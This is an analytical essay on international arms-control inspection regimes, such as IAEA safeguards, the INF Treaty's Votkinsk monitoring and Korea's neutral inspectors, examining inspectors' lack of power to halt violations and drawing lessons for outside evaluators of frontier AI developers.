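# Access without authority in international inspection regimes and its lessons for AI oversight

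## What does it mean to inspect without the power to stop?

International inspection means sending outsiders to check whether a state is keeping an agreement about its weapons, armed forces or nuclear material. It is one part of verification, which means gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties are complying. Inspectors' access is the set of rights a treaty gives them, such as counting missiles, measuring uranium, taking samples, reading a plant's records or questioning its staff. Few inspectors have also had a power to halt, which is a legal power of their own to stop the activity they are inspecting. The outside evaluators who began working inside frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) in 2026 do not have one either, so the record of the older regimes is now relevant to AI oversight.

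North Korea's case shows the difference between detecting a violation and having the power to stop it. In 1993 the United States used satellite images to support its charge that North Korea was violating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. It also accused North Korea of breaking its inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check civilian nuclear programmes. The matter went to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London research centre VERTIC, reports that the Council ultimately did not act on the non-compliance. The two Koreas, Japan and the United States worked out their own arrangement and left it to IAEA inspectors, who had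 no vote in any of these decisions, to verify it.

Written rules limit what nuclear inspectors can do. Under its safeguards system, the IAEA checks that declared nuclear material stays in peaceful use and that a state hides none. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) contains the two basic texts. Under the 1968 rules, the agency may not ask a state to stop building or running a nuclear facility "except by explicit decision of the Board" of Governors, the 35 member governments that run the agency. The rules also bar inspectors from operating a plant or directing its staff. The 1972 model agreement for NPT members repeats that ban, and an inspector who wants to see a particular operation has to ask the operator to carry it out.

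The two texts differ on the power to hold a shipment. Under the 1968 rules, safeguarded material could not leave a state until the agency had satisfied itself that one of several conditions held, for instance that it had arranged safeguards at the destination. This gave the agency, though not the inspector on the spot, a small power to halt transfers. The 1972 model removed that power. The state gives notice of a sizeable shipment, inspectors may identify and seal the material, and the transfer "shall not be delayed in any way" by anything the agency does or contemplates. Yet the 1972 model also widened access, from only the items that a state received or submitted under safeguards to all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities.

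### From observation to consequence

Five steps lead from an inspection to a change in what a state does: someone observes, reaches a finding, reports it, decides on a response, and carries out the response. A finding is an inspector's formal conclusion that the state kept a rule, broke it, or made compliance impossible to check. The table shows who is responsible for each step in three regimes: the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, IAEA safeguards, and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers.

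| Step | INF Treaty | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Each side's own inspectors | IAEA inspectors | OPCW inspectors |
| Reach a finding | Each government for itself | Inspectors first, then the Board forms its own view | Inspectors first, then the Executive Council of member states |
| Report | To a private two-party commission | Director General to Board, Board to Security Council and General Assembly | Executive Council to the conference of all members, which may refer the case to the UN |
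| Decide | Both governments, by consensus | Board on aid and supplies, Security Council on anything stronger | Council and conference on treaty measures, Security Council on anything stronger |
| Act | The other government, alone | UN member states | UN member states |

The IAEA's founding Statute gives nuclear inspectors access "at all times to all places and data", and to anyone whose job involves safeguarded material, as far as their accounting requires it. But the 1972 model agreement limits routine inspectors to the records and to "strategic points" agreed between the state and the agency, and lets the state object to individual inspectors. Inspectors who find non-compliance must report it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board agrees that a breach has occurred, it must call on the state to remedy it and inform all members, the Security Council and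 the General Assembly. The US Department of Energy (2021) describes such a report as a judgment that alerts other countries to a possible undeclared weapons programme.

The steps after that are optional. If the state does not correct the violation within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off nuclear assistance and ask for the return of supplied material and equipment. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, may suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds majority. A state that built its plant with its own uranium and its own engineers loses little from these measures. Only the Security Council can order penalties that would hurt such a state, and governments then have to apply them. UNIDIR and VERTIC say that states in practice ignore many Council resolutions, and that economic sanctions usually take too long to enforce an arms control agreement.

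The Board has even more discretion when inspectors cannot tell whether material is missing. Under the 1972 model, if the Board concludes that the agency cannot verify that no diversion has taken place, it may, but need not, make the same reports to the UN. Obstruction can therefore be safer for a state than a breach that inspectors can prove. Proven cases are rare. VCDNP (2022), a Vienna research centre on non-proliferation, counted six cases of safeguards non-compliance up to that year.

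The bilateral chain's main strength is that it is shorter. The government whose inspectors make a finding can respond without anyone's permission. But the joint commission has no third member to break a tie, so it can deadlock when relations are bad. The treaty provides no more powerful body to which an unresolved finding can be escalated, which leaves the complaining side with unilateral measures, the last of which is to leave the treaty.

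### Four grades of arrangement

Inspection arrangements fall into four grades, according to what a finding sets in motion.

The weakest grade consists of observers who only report. They tell whoever sent them what they saw, and nobody has to act on it. For example, the Stockholm Document of 1986 required European states to invite foreign observers to military activities involving more than 17,000 troops, to make a surprise attack harder to prepare. The observers had no say in how much weight their reports carried. The American and Soviet missile inspectors had far deeper access but were close to this grade, because the joint commission could not decide anything over the inspected party's objection.

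Inspectors' findings carry more weight when they go to a political body that can rule against the state concerned, as they do at the IAEA and the OPCW. The outcome then depends on how the members vote, and UNIDIR and VERTIC warn that treaty procedures do not guarantee that governments will act on credible evidence. Some will find it inconvenient to act, while others will dispute that the violation was intentional or refuse to carry out a decision that the rest have taken.

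An enforcement trigger removes some of that choice, because the parties agree in advance that a stated finding or event will bring a stated consequence. One such trigger is the reverse vote, under which something happens unless a body votes to prevent it. Arms control negotiators have used it for challenge inspections, which one state demands of another at short notice on suspicion of a breach. Under a "red light" procedure, the inspection goes ahead unless the treaty body votes to stop it, whereas a "green light" procedure requires a vote in favour. The red light procedure makes further access automatic, but a penalty still needs a decision. Tagging has a similar limit. If a treaty gives every permitted missile its own tag, any untagged missile is indisputably a violation, but the response remains undecided.

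Some inspectors can halt activities and seize or destroy items on their own authority. The best-known are those of the UN Special Commission, which the Security Council created after the 1991 Gulf War to rid Iraq of its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq accepted those terms under sanctions after a military defeat, rather than negotiating them as an equal party to a treaty, and any comparison with a voluntary regime has to allow for that.

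A single institution can have features of several grades. The IAEA Board's duty to inform the Security Council of a breach is a modest trigger, since it only means that another body learns of the breach. The Statute also gives the agency something closer to a licensing power, the right to approve the design of nuclear facilities to ensure that they will not further any military purpose. The 1968 rules reduced this to a review whose "sole purpose" is to check that inspectors will be able to do their work there.

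### Three rights that go by the name of veto

An inspector with a veto over the activity itself can halt it at the site, before it starts or while it is under way.

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a Security Council resolution. The veto applies when the Council decides how to respond to a case and does not affect what inspectors may look at. A state protected by one of the five can therefore admit inspectors, fail the inspection and still escape a collective penalty. No member of the IAEA Board has a veto. Each has one vote and a simple majority settles most questions, so no single government can keep a case from reaching the Council, even if the Council then does little about it.

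The inspected party may also hold a veto over publication. Under the 1972 model, the Board may publish even a summary of the nuclear material under safeguards only if the states directly concerned agree. The Board can still receive specific information in confidence, so a state that withholds consent keeps information from the public but not from the body that makes the decisions. AI developers have a comparable right to redact stated kinds of information from an evaluator's published report. This right does more harm to oversight when the evaluator has no such board to receive the full version.

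### How common each arrangement is

Researchers at the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University, Sweden, maintain a database of arms control agreements since 1817. They released it in June 2024 and extended it a year later, according to the centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. In April 2026, about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and students spent two days studying the data for lessons for AI. The figures below come from that exercise, which was done quickly, though most of the counts are simple.

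*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly 40% of the 128 agreements have no oversight. In others, the parties can raise concerns with one another, or they report on themselves and nobody checks. Only 31 agreements, about a quarter, contain what the database classes as verified compliance mechanisms, with 99 such mechanisms between them. Even 31 overstates the number of inspection regimes, because it includes the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification organisation.

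*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) sorts the 99 mechanisms by who does the checking. In bilateral agreements, the parties inspect each other in 58 of 61 cases. That is nearly true by definition, since two states that sign a treaty seldom have anyone else to send. The multilateral result is more informative. The parties inspect one another in 53% of those 38 mechanisms, a body created by the treaty inspects in 26%, and an existing outside body inspects in 21%. So governments usually inspect each other directly, rather than relying on the international inspectorate that most people picture. Wan and colleagues describe verified compliance as the work of an independent body such as the IAEA, which fits only about a fifth of the mechanisms.

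Institutions do have a larger role where suspicion is highest. Treaties assign them 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the data. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that institutional credibility matters in adversarial cases. They may be right, but 13 is a small number, and the data count treaty clauses rather than inspections that took place. UNIDIR and VERTIC observed in 2003 that states had seldom used challenge inspections.

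None of these counts gives the share of agreements in each of the four grades, because they leave out what follows a finding. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), the most elaborate attempt to measure strength, has the same gap. It scores the 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six variables, including the number of mechanisms, the depth of access, the independence of the inspectors and the automaticity of triggers (whether a state can delay or refuse an inspection). No variable measures a power to halt, so a high score means that inspectors could observe well. The highest scores went to START I (58.69), New START (56.84) and the INF Treaty (53.74), all agreements between Washington and Moscow whose inspectors had no power to stop anything.

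*Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) tested whether demanding verification deters states from ratifying treaties they have signed. It used the number of verification mechanisms as a rough measure of intrusiveness, though a treaty that lists several kinds of inspection separately may score higher than one that grants a single sweeping right. It found no statistically significant relationship, and if anything a slightly smaller gap between signature and ratification where verification was heavier. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants stronger inspectors, but the test covers only agreements that governments were willing to conclude. Major powers blocked a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, before there was anything to sign, so their refusal does not count towards a ratification gap.

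## How could watching alone restrain anyone?

Inspectors with no power to halt a violation can still affect what a government does, because a government planning one has to consider who will find out and how they will react. *Arms inspection* (Finkelstein, 1962) gives inspection three functions: to deter violations, to detect them, and to reassure each party that the others are keeping the agreement. Fear of detection is the most familiar way access changes conduct, but there are at least four others.

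Inspection can reassure the government that sends the inspectors. If that government can see that a rival is not building missiles, it can save the money it would have spent matching them. A complying state therefore has its own reason to admit inspectors. Finkelstein added that such a state can usually demonstrate its compliance better than any outsider, so an inspection system should give it opportunities to do so.

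Access also produces evidence that third parties may believe. An international inspectorate has a better chance of being believed than a single government, whose own intelligence often fails to persuade its friends. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) shows this failure from American experience. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, the "Yellow Rain" allegations, but it convinced so few allies that many decided they could not trust Washington with evidence.

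Inspections also make concealment harder. According to the IAEA, a state hiding a diversion of nuclear material might falsify records, tamper with the agency's surveillance equipment, borrow material from another plant while inspectors are present, or replace real fuel assemblies with dummies. Each deception takes people and time, and is something else an inspector might notice. Access can therefore slow a secret programme without exposing it. It does not always expose much. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) recounts that Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years after the Gulf War, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law happened to defect.

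Finally, a government that openly shuts inspectors out alerts its rivals at once, whereas secret cheating may go unnoticed for some time. Finkelstein observed that a break in the flow of information creates doubt even without evidence of a violation, and the 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary treats denial of access as a possible anomaly. But this can be a false alarm, because a government may also shut inspectors out to protect other secrets, as Iraq did in the 1990s.

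### The deterrence condition

Fear of detection restrains a government only if the penalty it expects is larger than what it hopes to gain. In the simplest version, the threat deters cheating when:

**probability of detection × probability of a response × penalty > gain**

The probability of a response is the chance that somebody with the power to impose the penalty does so once inspectors have detected the violation. Suppose a government would gain 10 from a violation and lose 50 from the penalty. If the chance of detection is 0.6 and the chance of a response is 0.2, the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.2 × 50 = 6, which is less than the gain, so the government benefits from cheating. Perfect detection would raise the expected penalty only to 10, which equals the gain and leaves the government indifferent. If detection stays at 0.6 and the chance of a response rises to 0.5, the expected penalty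 is 15 and cheating becomes a net loss. With detection at 0.6, the government breaks even when the chance of a response is one in three.

These numbers are invented, and they apply only if the violator keeps its gain even after a penalty. If the response also takes the gain away, for instance by destroying the new weapons, the violator loses 60 rather than 50. With a 0.2 chance of response, the expected loss is then 12 if detection is certain, which is just enough to deter, but only 7.2 if the chance of detection is 0.6. Better access can raise the probability of detection, but it does little to raise the probability of a response, which depends on other governments or on an enforcement trigger.

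Around 1960, negotiators were preoccupied with how to detect secret nuclear tests. In a RAND Corporation memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), and then in a *Foreign Affairs* article, *After Detection – What?* (1961), the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that even a very high probability of detection would not deter a government that thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

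Iklé considered the possible reactions to a violation and thought most of them weak. People around the world soon forget a violation. Political and economic sanctions affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and the injured government may not want to endanger policies that matter more to it. Military measures that merely restore the earlier balance also deter poorly, because they take away the violator's gain without adding a penalty. He summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Only measures that left the violator worse off than before would reliably deter, and they would require the injured side to accept a "double sacrifice" of higher defence spending and a more dangerous military competition.

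Some critics of arms control think governments are still reluctant to respond to violations. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the arms control process, and keeps complying with agreements its opponents have abandoned.

The main reply to Iklé is that governments have since developed many of the means of responding to violations that were missing when he wrote. Roberts counted more than 30 arms control measures that the United States joined between 1961 and 2001, many of which created commissions or agencies to deal with compliance. Governments also learned to coordinate sanctions and target them more precisely. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States in the 1990s, said sanctions were instrumental in influencing its leaders.

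This reply is only partly convincing, because a larger institution also has more members that a given violation does not threaten. Roberts noted that Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's breach and East Asian states took little in Iraq's. He found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance without regime change, and he judged that the means of responding to violations had improved much more than the results.

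### Inspection as a game

Game theorists have worked on the same problem since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned the first serious studies. In *Inspection games in arms control*, Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) describe an inspection game as a contest between an inspector and a state that may have an interest in violating an obligation and plans any violation strategically. Ideally, the inspection scheme makes compliance the state's best choice.

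*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) gives a simple model of how inspection deters cheating. A state receives 0 if it complies, gains *d* if it cheats without detection, and loses *b* if inspectors detect it. Let β be the probability that inspectors miss a violation. The state complies when (1 − β)*b* > β*d*, or when β < *b*/(*b* + *d*). If the gain is 10 and the loss is 50, a detection probability of about 17% would be enough to deter cheating. The IAEA's 2001 glossary gives two detection probabilities that the agency used in planning its checks of nuclear accounts, 90% for "high" and 20% for "low", and both would be enough in this example.

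The result is this favourable because detection in Avenhaus's version always brings the penalty and removes the gain. Iklé's whole problem lies in the value of *b*. If governments respond to only one detected violation in five, the detection probability needed rises from 17% to 83%, even when their response removes the gain.

The game is more useful for understanding what inspectors can do for themselves. Suppose inspections sometimes produce false alarms, which harm both sides. If the inspector were certain that the state would comply, inspecting could only produce false alarms, so it would prefer not to inspect. The state could then cheat safely. Certain compliance is therefore not a stable outcome, and in equilibrium the state sometimes cheats.

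Avenhaus shows that an inspector can avoid this by committing first. It always inspects, and it credibly announces how sensitive its tests will be. More sensitive tests miss fewer violations but raise more false alarms, so the inspector chooses the lowest false-alarm rate at which the state no longer gains by cheating, and the state complies. Von Stengel (2014) studied a related problem, first posed by Dresher, in which an inspector must spread a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods. Von Stengel finds that the inspector can again induce compliance by committing to a strategy, but only while some inspections remain. To make such a commitment, an inspectorate needs a budget and a right of access that the inspected state cannot interrupt, but it does not need the power to halt anything.

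Officials and political scientists have often objected that these game-theoretic models treat a state as a potential cheat even after it has ratified a treaty. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show compliance to be an equilibrium without working out what a state would gain by violating the treaty. That is a fair answer, but the harder problem is that nobody can measure how much a particular government values a bomb or the lifting of sanctions. The IAEA says that the deterrent effect of safeguards should grow with its ability to detect violations, but calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". The models are useful for comparing inspection schemes but much less useful for predicting whether a given state will cheat.

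### Detection in time

A penalty may deter even if it would arrive years late. Preventing the violation is more demanding, since the response has to come before the violator reaches the forbidden result:

**time to detect + time to decide + time to act < breakout time**

Breakout time is the time between the decision to cheat and the forbidden result, such as a finished bomb. The two conditions are connected, because a state that has completed a new weapon is harder to coerce. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the state's rival must then offer it better terms to avoid a conflict. Detecting a violation late can therefore also make a response less likely.

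The IAEA's safeguards glossary quantifies part of this problem. A "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. "Conversion time" is how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. The timeliness goals in the 2001 edition are target times for detecting the sudden removal of a significant quantity.

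| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxides and other pure compounds not yet used in a reactor | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20%, including natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

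The detection goals leave little or no time for anyone to decide or act. An agency that took the full month to notice missing plutonium metal could be about three weeks too late to stop someone from making bomb parts. For used fuel and low-enriched uranium, the goal equals the longest estimated conversion time, so an agency that met the goal on the last day would detect even the slowest violator only as they finished.

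In practice the situation is somewhat better. The conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested every facility it needs and has the non-nuclear parts of the bomb ready. They also leave out the time to transport the material and assemble the weapon. The goals are outer limits, and inspectors may notice a removal much earlier. The glossary allows longer goals for states in which the agency has found no sign of undeclared material or activities, on the reasoning that such states probably lack the secret plants that conversion would require.

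Even with these allowances, most of the delay is likely to come after detection. When Roberts wrote in 2001, nearly a decade of effort had failed to restore compliance in either Iraq or North Korea. Giving inspectors the power to halt a violation would shorten the time to decide and act, perhaps to hours, but they would still have to detect it first.

Frequent inspection can partly make up for a weak penalty. Avenhaus models a facility that receives one thorough inspection at the end of the year, which always detects a violation, and less thorough ones in between. The state's profit from cheating grows steadily until detection. If the penalty is larger than the profit from a full undetected year, the state complies without any interim inspections. If it is smaller, inspectors have reason to come more often. A nuclear weapons programme does not fit this pattern of steady growth well, because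 most of its value comes at the end, when the weapon exists.

### How much can a state afford to show?

Governments resist inspectors who cannot stop anything, even if more access means better and earlier detection. Coe and Vaynman attribute this resistance to what inspectors see besides the weapons they are looking for. An inspector who confirms that a military base holds no forbidden missiles may also learn how to attack the base.

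In one model of arms control, one state might arm and another monitors it and can respond with war, sanctions or its own arms build-up. An agreement can last only if monitoring is good enough to make secret cheating unattractive, but reveals so little of military use that the monitoring state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned. The first condition sets a minimum level of access and the second sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible, however much money it would save both sides.

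The model's results are much more hopeful when monitoring exposes nothing of military value. Some imperfect level of access will then always support an agreement, even if cheating is very tempting. The inspected state is better off under the agreement than without it, and the prospect of losing those benefits does much to deter cheating. No international body has to vote for this penalty, because the other side just goes back to arming or fighting. Coe and Vaynman assume, however, that the other side will act on the cheating it detects, which Iklé doubted.

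Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their largest warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see one under construction. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, but Britain refused to accept inspectors. In 1932 the Admiralty feared that they would discover how far its stocks of war material had run down. If France learned of this, Britain's guarantee to defend it would be worth less.

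In Iraq, the sites that inspectors most needed to see were the ones that protected Saddam Hussein. The security office that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded him, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits to these sites, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this conflict between transparency and security, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and the 2003 war would not have happened. Their claim about inspection is plausible and well documented, but their claim about the war is a guess about a decision that had many causes.

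The INF Treaty shows that the conflict can become less severe. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. It later proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving the plant without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet political leaders decided that their military's objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting its strength. The facilities had hardly changed, so how severe the conflict is depends partly on how inspections are designed and partly on who judges the risk.

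Coe and Vaynman report that the arms races in these three settings account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the trade-off important, but it does not mean the trade-off caused 40% of the failures to control arms.

Coe and Vaynman accept that careful design can separate what inspectors need to know from what they should not see, and they suggest handing the inspection to a third party that reports only whether the state is complying. Both sides would have to trust that third party, however, and the penetration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why they might not. Satellites and other national technical means avoid the problem for objects large enough to see from outside. A government can also settle for partial access, as the United States did in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which closely covered reactors and centrifuge plants but not the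 military bases where work on a bomb's explosives might take place.

Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, puts a different question first: why would adversaries want to negotiate at all? If a government wants the weapons more than it wants an agreement, no inspection design will help. Coe and Vaynman's own account of Iraq gives this some support, since Saddam planned to restart his weapons programmes once sanctions ended.

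## What did inspectors achieve when they could only watch and report?

Observers who could only watch and report have had very different results. In Korea, neutral inspectors saw little of the traffic they had come to check, and the arms limit they monitored lasted less than four years. From 1988, American and Soviet inspectors verified the destruction of 2,692 missiles. A worldwide sensor network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017 but prevented none of them. Most of the difference comes from how much the observers could see and whether the governments involved wanted an agreement to last.

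### Korea's neutral inspectors

The Korean War ended in July 1953 with an armistice between the American-led United Nations Command, which defended South Korea, and the North Korean and Chinese armies. The armistice barred both sides from building up their forces. Each side could replace departing troops man for man and worn-out weapons piece for piece, but only through five named ports of entry, which included railway towns and airfields. The armistice text in "The World and Japan" Database (1953) assigned a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to check this traffic, with ten inspection teams at the ports and ten mobile teams to investigate reported violations elsewhere.

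The commission had four members: Sweden and Switzerland, nominated by the United Nations Command, and Poland and Czechoslovakia, nominated by the other side. It could split two against two, and no one had a casting vote. It reported to a Military Armistice Commission of five officers from each side, which had no chairman and could settle violations only by negotiation. Enforcement was left to the opposing commanders, whose own forces were under inspection.

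During the armistice talks, the United Nations Command asked for inspection anywhere in Korea, by land or air, but the other side refused. Gabriel Jonsson's *Peace-keeping in the Korean Peninsula* (2009) describes how little the compromise covered. More than 99% of the land border and coastline lay outside the teams' control. The North's five ports of entry did not include its main harbour, Pyongyang airport or most of its border stations. Teams in the North had to announce railway inspections up to two hours ahead and usually found the station empty. At Manp'o, trains from China passed through a tunnel before they reached the inspectors, and anyone could unload them on the way. Jonsson relies heavily on Swedish and Swiss accounts, which agree that real inspection in the North was impossible, and found no Polish or Czech accounts to compare them with.

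One early case shows how an inspection could fail even when inspectors reached the right place. In October 1953 the United Nations Command asked for a mobile team to visit Uiju airfield, where it believed North Korea had brought in crated jet fighters from China after the armistice. The Polish and Czech members delayed the team's departure. When the team arrived, its hosts drove it around the airfield for 25 minutes. The Swedish and Swiss inspectors saw camouflaged jets and asked for the flight logs, which might have shown when the aircraft arrived. The hosts refused, saying that both the logs and the aircraft were military secrets. The commission could not agree on what the team had found and sent no report. Over the next few months, the Polish and Czech delegations blocked six more requests for mobile inspections in the North.

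Inspectors in the South had more freedom at first, though they too depended largely on what the United Nations Command told them. In April 1954 the Command imposed restrictions like those in the North. The South Korean government, which had refused to sign the armistice, organised mass demonstrations against the commission and regarded its Polish and Czech members as spies. By early 1956, according to the head of the Swiss delegation, inspectors checked a southern harbour by hovering about 50 metres above it in a helicopter with covered windows, while an American officer briefly opened the door a little.

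On 31 May 1956 the United Nations Command announced that it was suspending the inspection provisions in the South. The teams began leaving the southern ports on 9 June, and the commission withdrew its northern teams within days. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Command's report to the United Nations, the Command justified the suspension as a "remedial step" against a party that had broken its side of a contract. On 21 June 1957 the Command declared that it would also no longer be bound by the arms limit until the military balance was restored and the other side showed it was willing to comply. By early 1958 American nuclear weapons were in South Korea.

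The complaint about obstruction was well founded. By May 1955 the United Nations Command had reported 16,141 movements of combat aircraft, and the northern side had reported none. But the Command also had its own reasons to want the arms limit gone. Jonsson recounts that in January 1955 its commander proposed dropping both the commission and the limit, and that American officials found it hard to prove the violations that would justify this. The commander was still pressing for both changes in November 1956. The failed inspections therefore provided a legal argument for a rearmament that he already favoured.

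China and North Korea, whose side had obstructed the inspectors first, wanted the commission to stay. Jonsson suggests they valued its freedom to inspect the South. Sweden and Switzerland, whose inspectors were the most diligent, repeatedly asked whether they could leave.

The power to halt shipments would have changed little. The commission would have needed a majority to use it, and it could not get a majority even to send a team to an airfield. Its inspectors also could not have stopped trains they never saw. Some Swedish and Swiss officers thought the inspectors' presence had a calming effect and reminded both armies that someone was watching, though Jonsson warns against overvaluing this. The ceasefire outlasted the inspections, but Paul Mohn, the Swedish general on the commission, gave much of the credit to the demilitarised zone that kept the armies apart.

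### What missile inspectors could do

American and Soviet inspectors had far better access under the 1987 INF Treaty. It required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres within three years, and never to have such missiles again. The treaty text in the Reagan Library (1987) provides for the following inspections:

| Inspection | What inspectors checked | Timing and limit |
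|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Declared numbers of missiles and launchers at the listed sites | Once, between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect |
| Elimination | The destruction of missiles and launchers | Throughout the process |
| Close-out | That a base or support site had ended its treaty-related work | Within 60 days of the scheduled closure |
| Short-notice | Numbers at remaining sites, and that closed sites stayed closed | 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five, then 10 a year for five |
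| Continuous monitoring | Vehicles leaving one missile plant in each country | Round the clock for up to 13 years, with at most 30 inspectors |

For a short-notice inspection, a team gave at least 16 hours' notice of its arrival in the country but did not say which site it would inspect. It named the site between four and 24 hours after landing, and the hosts then had nine hours to get the team there. Within the first hour, they also had to stop any missiles, launchers or related equipment covered by the treaty from leaving the site. This freeze was the closest the treaty came to giving inspectors the power to halt activity. Inspectors triggered it by naming a site, but the hosts carried it out, and it lasted only until the inspectors arrived.

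Inspectors could count, measure and weigh at the site, but they could not interfere with the work there. On short-notice visits, they had to ask their hosts to take photographs. If the hosts could not clear up a question during the visit, it went into the inspection report with the photographs for the two governments to handle.

The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) lists 851 American inspections over 13 years and 540 by the Soviet Union and its successors. There was more to inspect on the Soviet side, which had 133 declared facilities to the Americans' 31. The United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, most of them by burning, blowing up, crushing or cutting. American inspectors observed each Soviet elimination, and the treaty required the inspection team's leader to confirm the result in writing. Both countries finished the eliminations in May 1991, within the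 three-year deadline.

This disarmament happened because Reagan and Gorbachev had already agreed to it, not because of the inspectors, and both governments destroyed the missiles voluntarily. The inspections let each government give up its missiles knowing that the other was doing the same. That was a considerable achievement between two countries that had never before allowed each other's inspectors such access, but it depended on both governments wanting to disarm, and neither side in Korea did.

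### The dispute at Votkinsk

The most serious test of the inspectors' lack of authority came at the missile plant in Votkinsk, a town near the Urals. The plant had produced the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and now produced the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile. The National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections* explains that the two looked very similar from outside, so the United States wanted inspectors at the gates to make sure no SS-20 left. Soviet inspectors did the same work at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had produced the American Pershing II.

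The Americans installed CargoScan, an X-ray machine large enough for railway wagons, to see inside missile canisters without opening them. In late February 1990, Soviet officials objected to how the Americans would store its magnetic tapes and how both sides would operate it, and questioned whether it was safe. According to the history of the US On-Site Inspection Agency, which the Federation of American Scientists has put online, the plant announced on 1 March that a wagon carrying a missile was about to leave. The inspectors measured it by hand and asked to scan it, but the Soviet side refused because it had not yet accepted that CargoScan was ready for use. The two sides agreed to park the wagon in a building inside the American compound, where inspectors watched it constantly while the two governments discussed the problem.

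The wagon stayed there for eight days. On the evening of 9 March, Soviet officials announced that they were taking it out immediately and that more missiles would follow without scans. The American commander at the site, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, had no right to stop them. He declared that the Soviet side had denied the United States its treaty rights. He also ordered photographs and used another provision of the treaty to have the canister opened so that inspectors could look inside. Two more missiles left the same day after inspectors had checked the wagons by hand, again without a scan and over American objections.

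Secretary of State James Baker then protested to Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze. Experts from both governments spent five days at Votkinsk going through the procedures. They agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what CargoScan could do under the treaty, and by the end of March inspectors were scanning the wagons. Lifflander (2015) calls the affair "a rare low point" in the treaty's history.

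Three missiles had left without a scan, but the inspectors had measured them and looked inside one canister. The power to halt shipments would have kept the missiles at the gate for a few more weeks. It would also have allowed American officers to detain treaty-permitted Soviet intercontinental missiles over a procedural dispute, and it is hard to imagine Moscow agreeing to that in 1987. The inspectors managed without this power because they could check the missiles another way, and because foreign ministers who wanted the treaty to work took up their complaint within weeks. Both governments were also negotiating START, a treaty on longer-range missiles that would probably need inspectors at missile plants too.

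### A joint commission and the right to leave

Most disagreements never reached the foreign ministers. At Magna, the two team chiefs settled minor issues in weekly meetings. Questions that the people on site could not settle went to their governments and then to the Special Verification Commission in Geneva, which either government could convene. The commission met 26 times in 13 years, according to the State Department. Its main product was a memorandum of agreement on inspection procedures, signed in December 1989 and amended 16 times by 2001. The On-Site Inspection Agency's history describes a close link between experience at the plant gates and the talks in Geneva.

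The commission was good at solving practical problems when both governments wanted them solved. It was much less useful against deliberate cheating because it could not rule against either party. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes it as a forum where the two sides could "theoretically" resolve questions about compliance.

If the commission could not settle a dispute, the treaty left the injured government with a right to withdraw, provided it gave six months' notice and stated which "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. This right served in place of enforcement as long as both governments valued the treaty, because the risk of losing it gave each a reason to comply and to settle disputes like the one at Votkinsk. But a threat to withdraw is weak against a government that no longer values the treaty, and withdrawing frees the violator from the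 limit it has broken.

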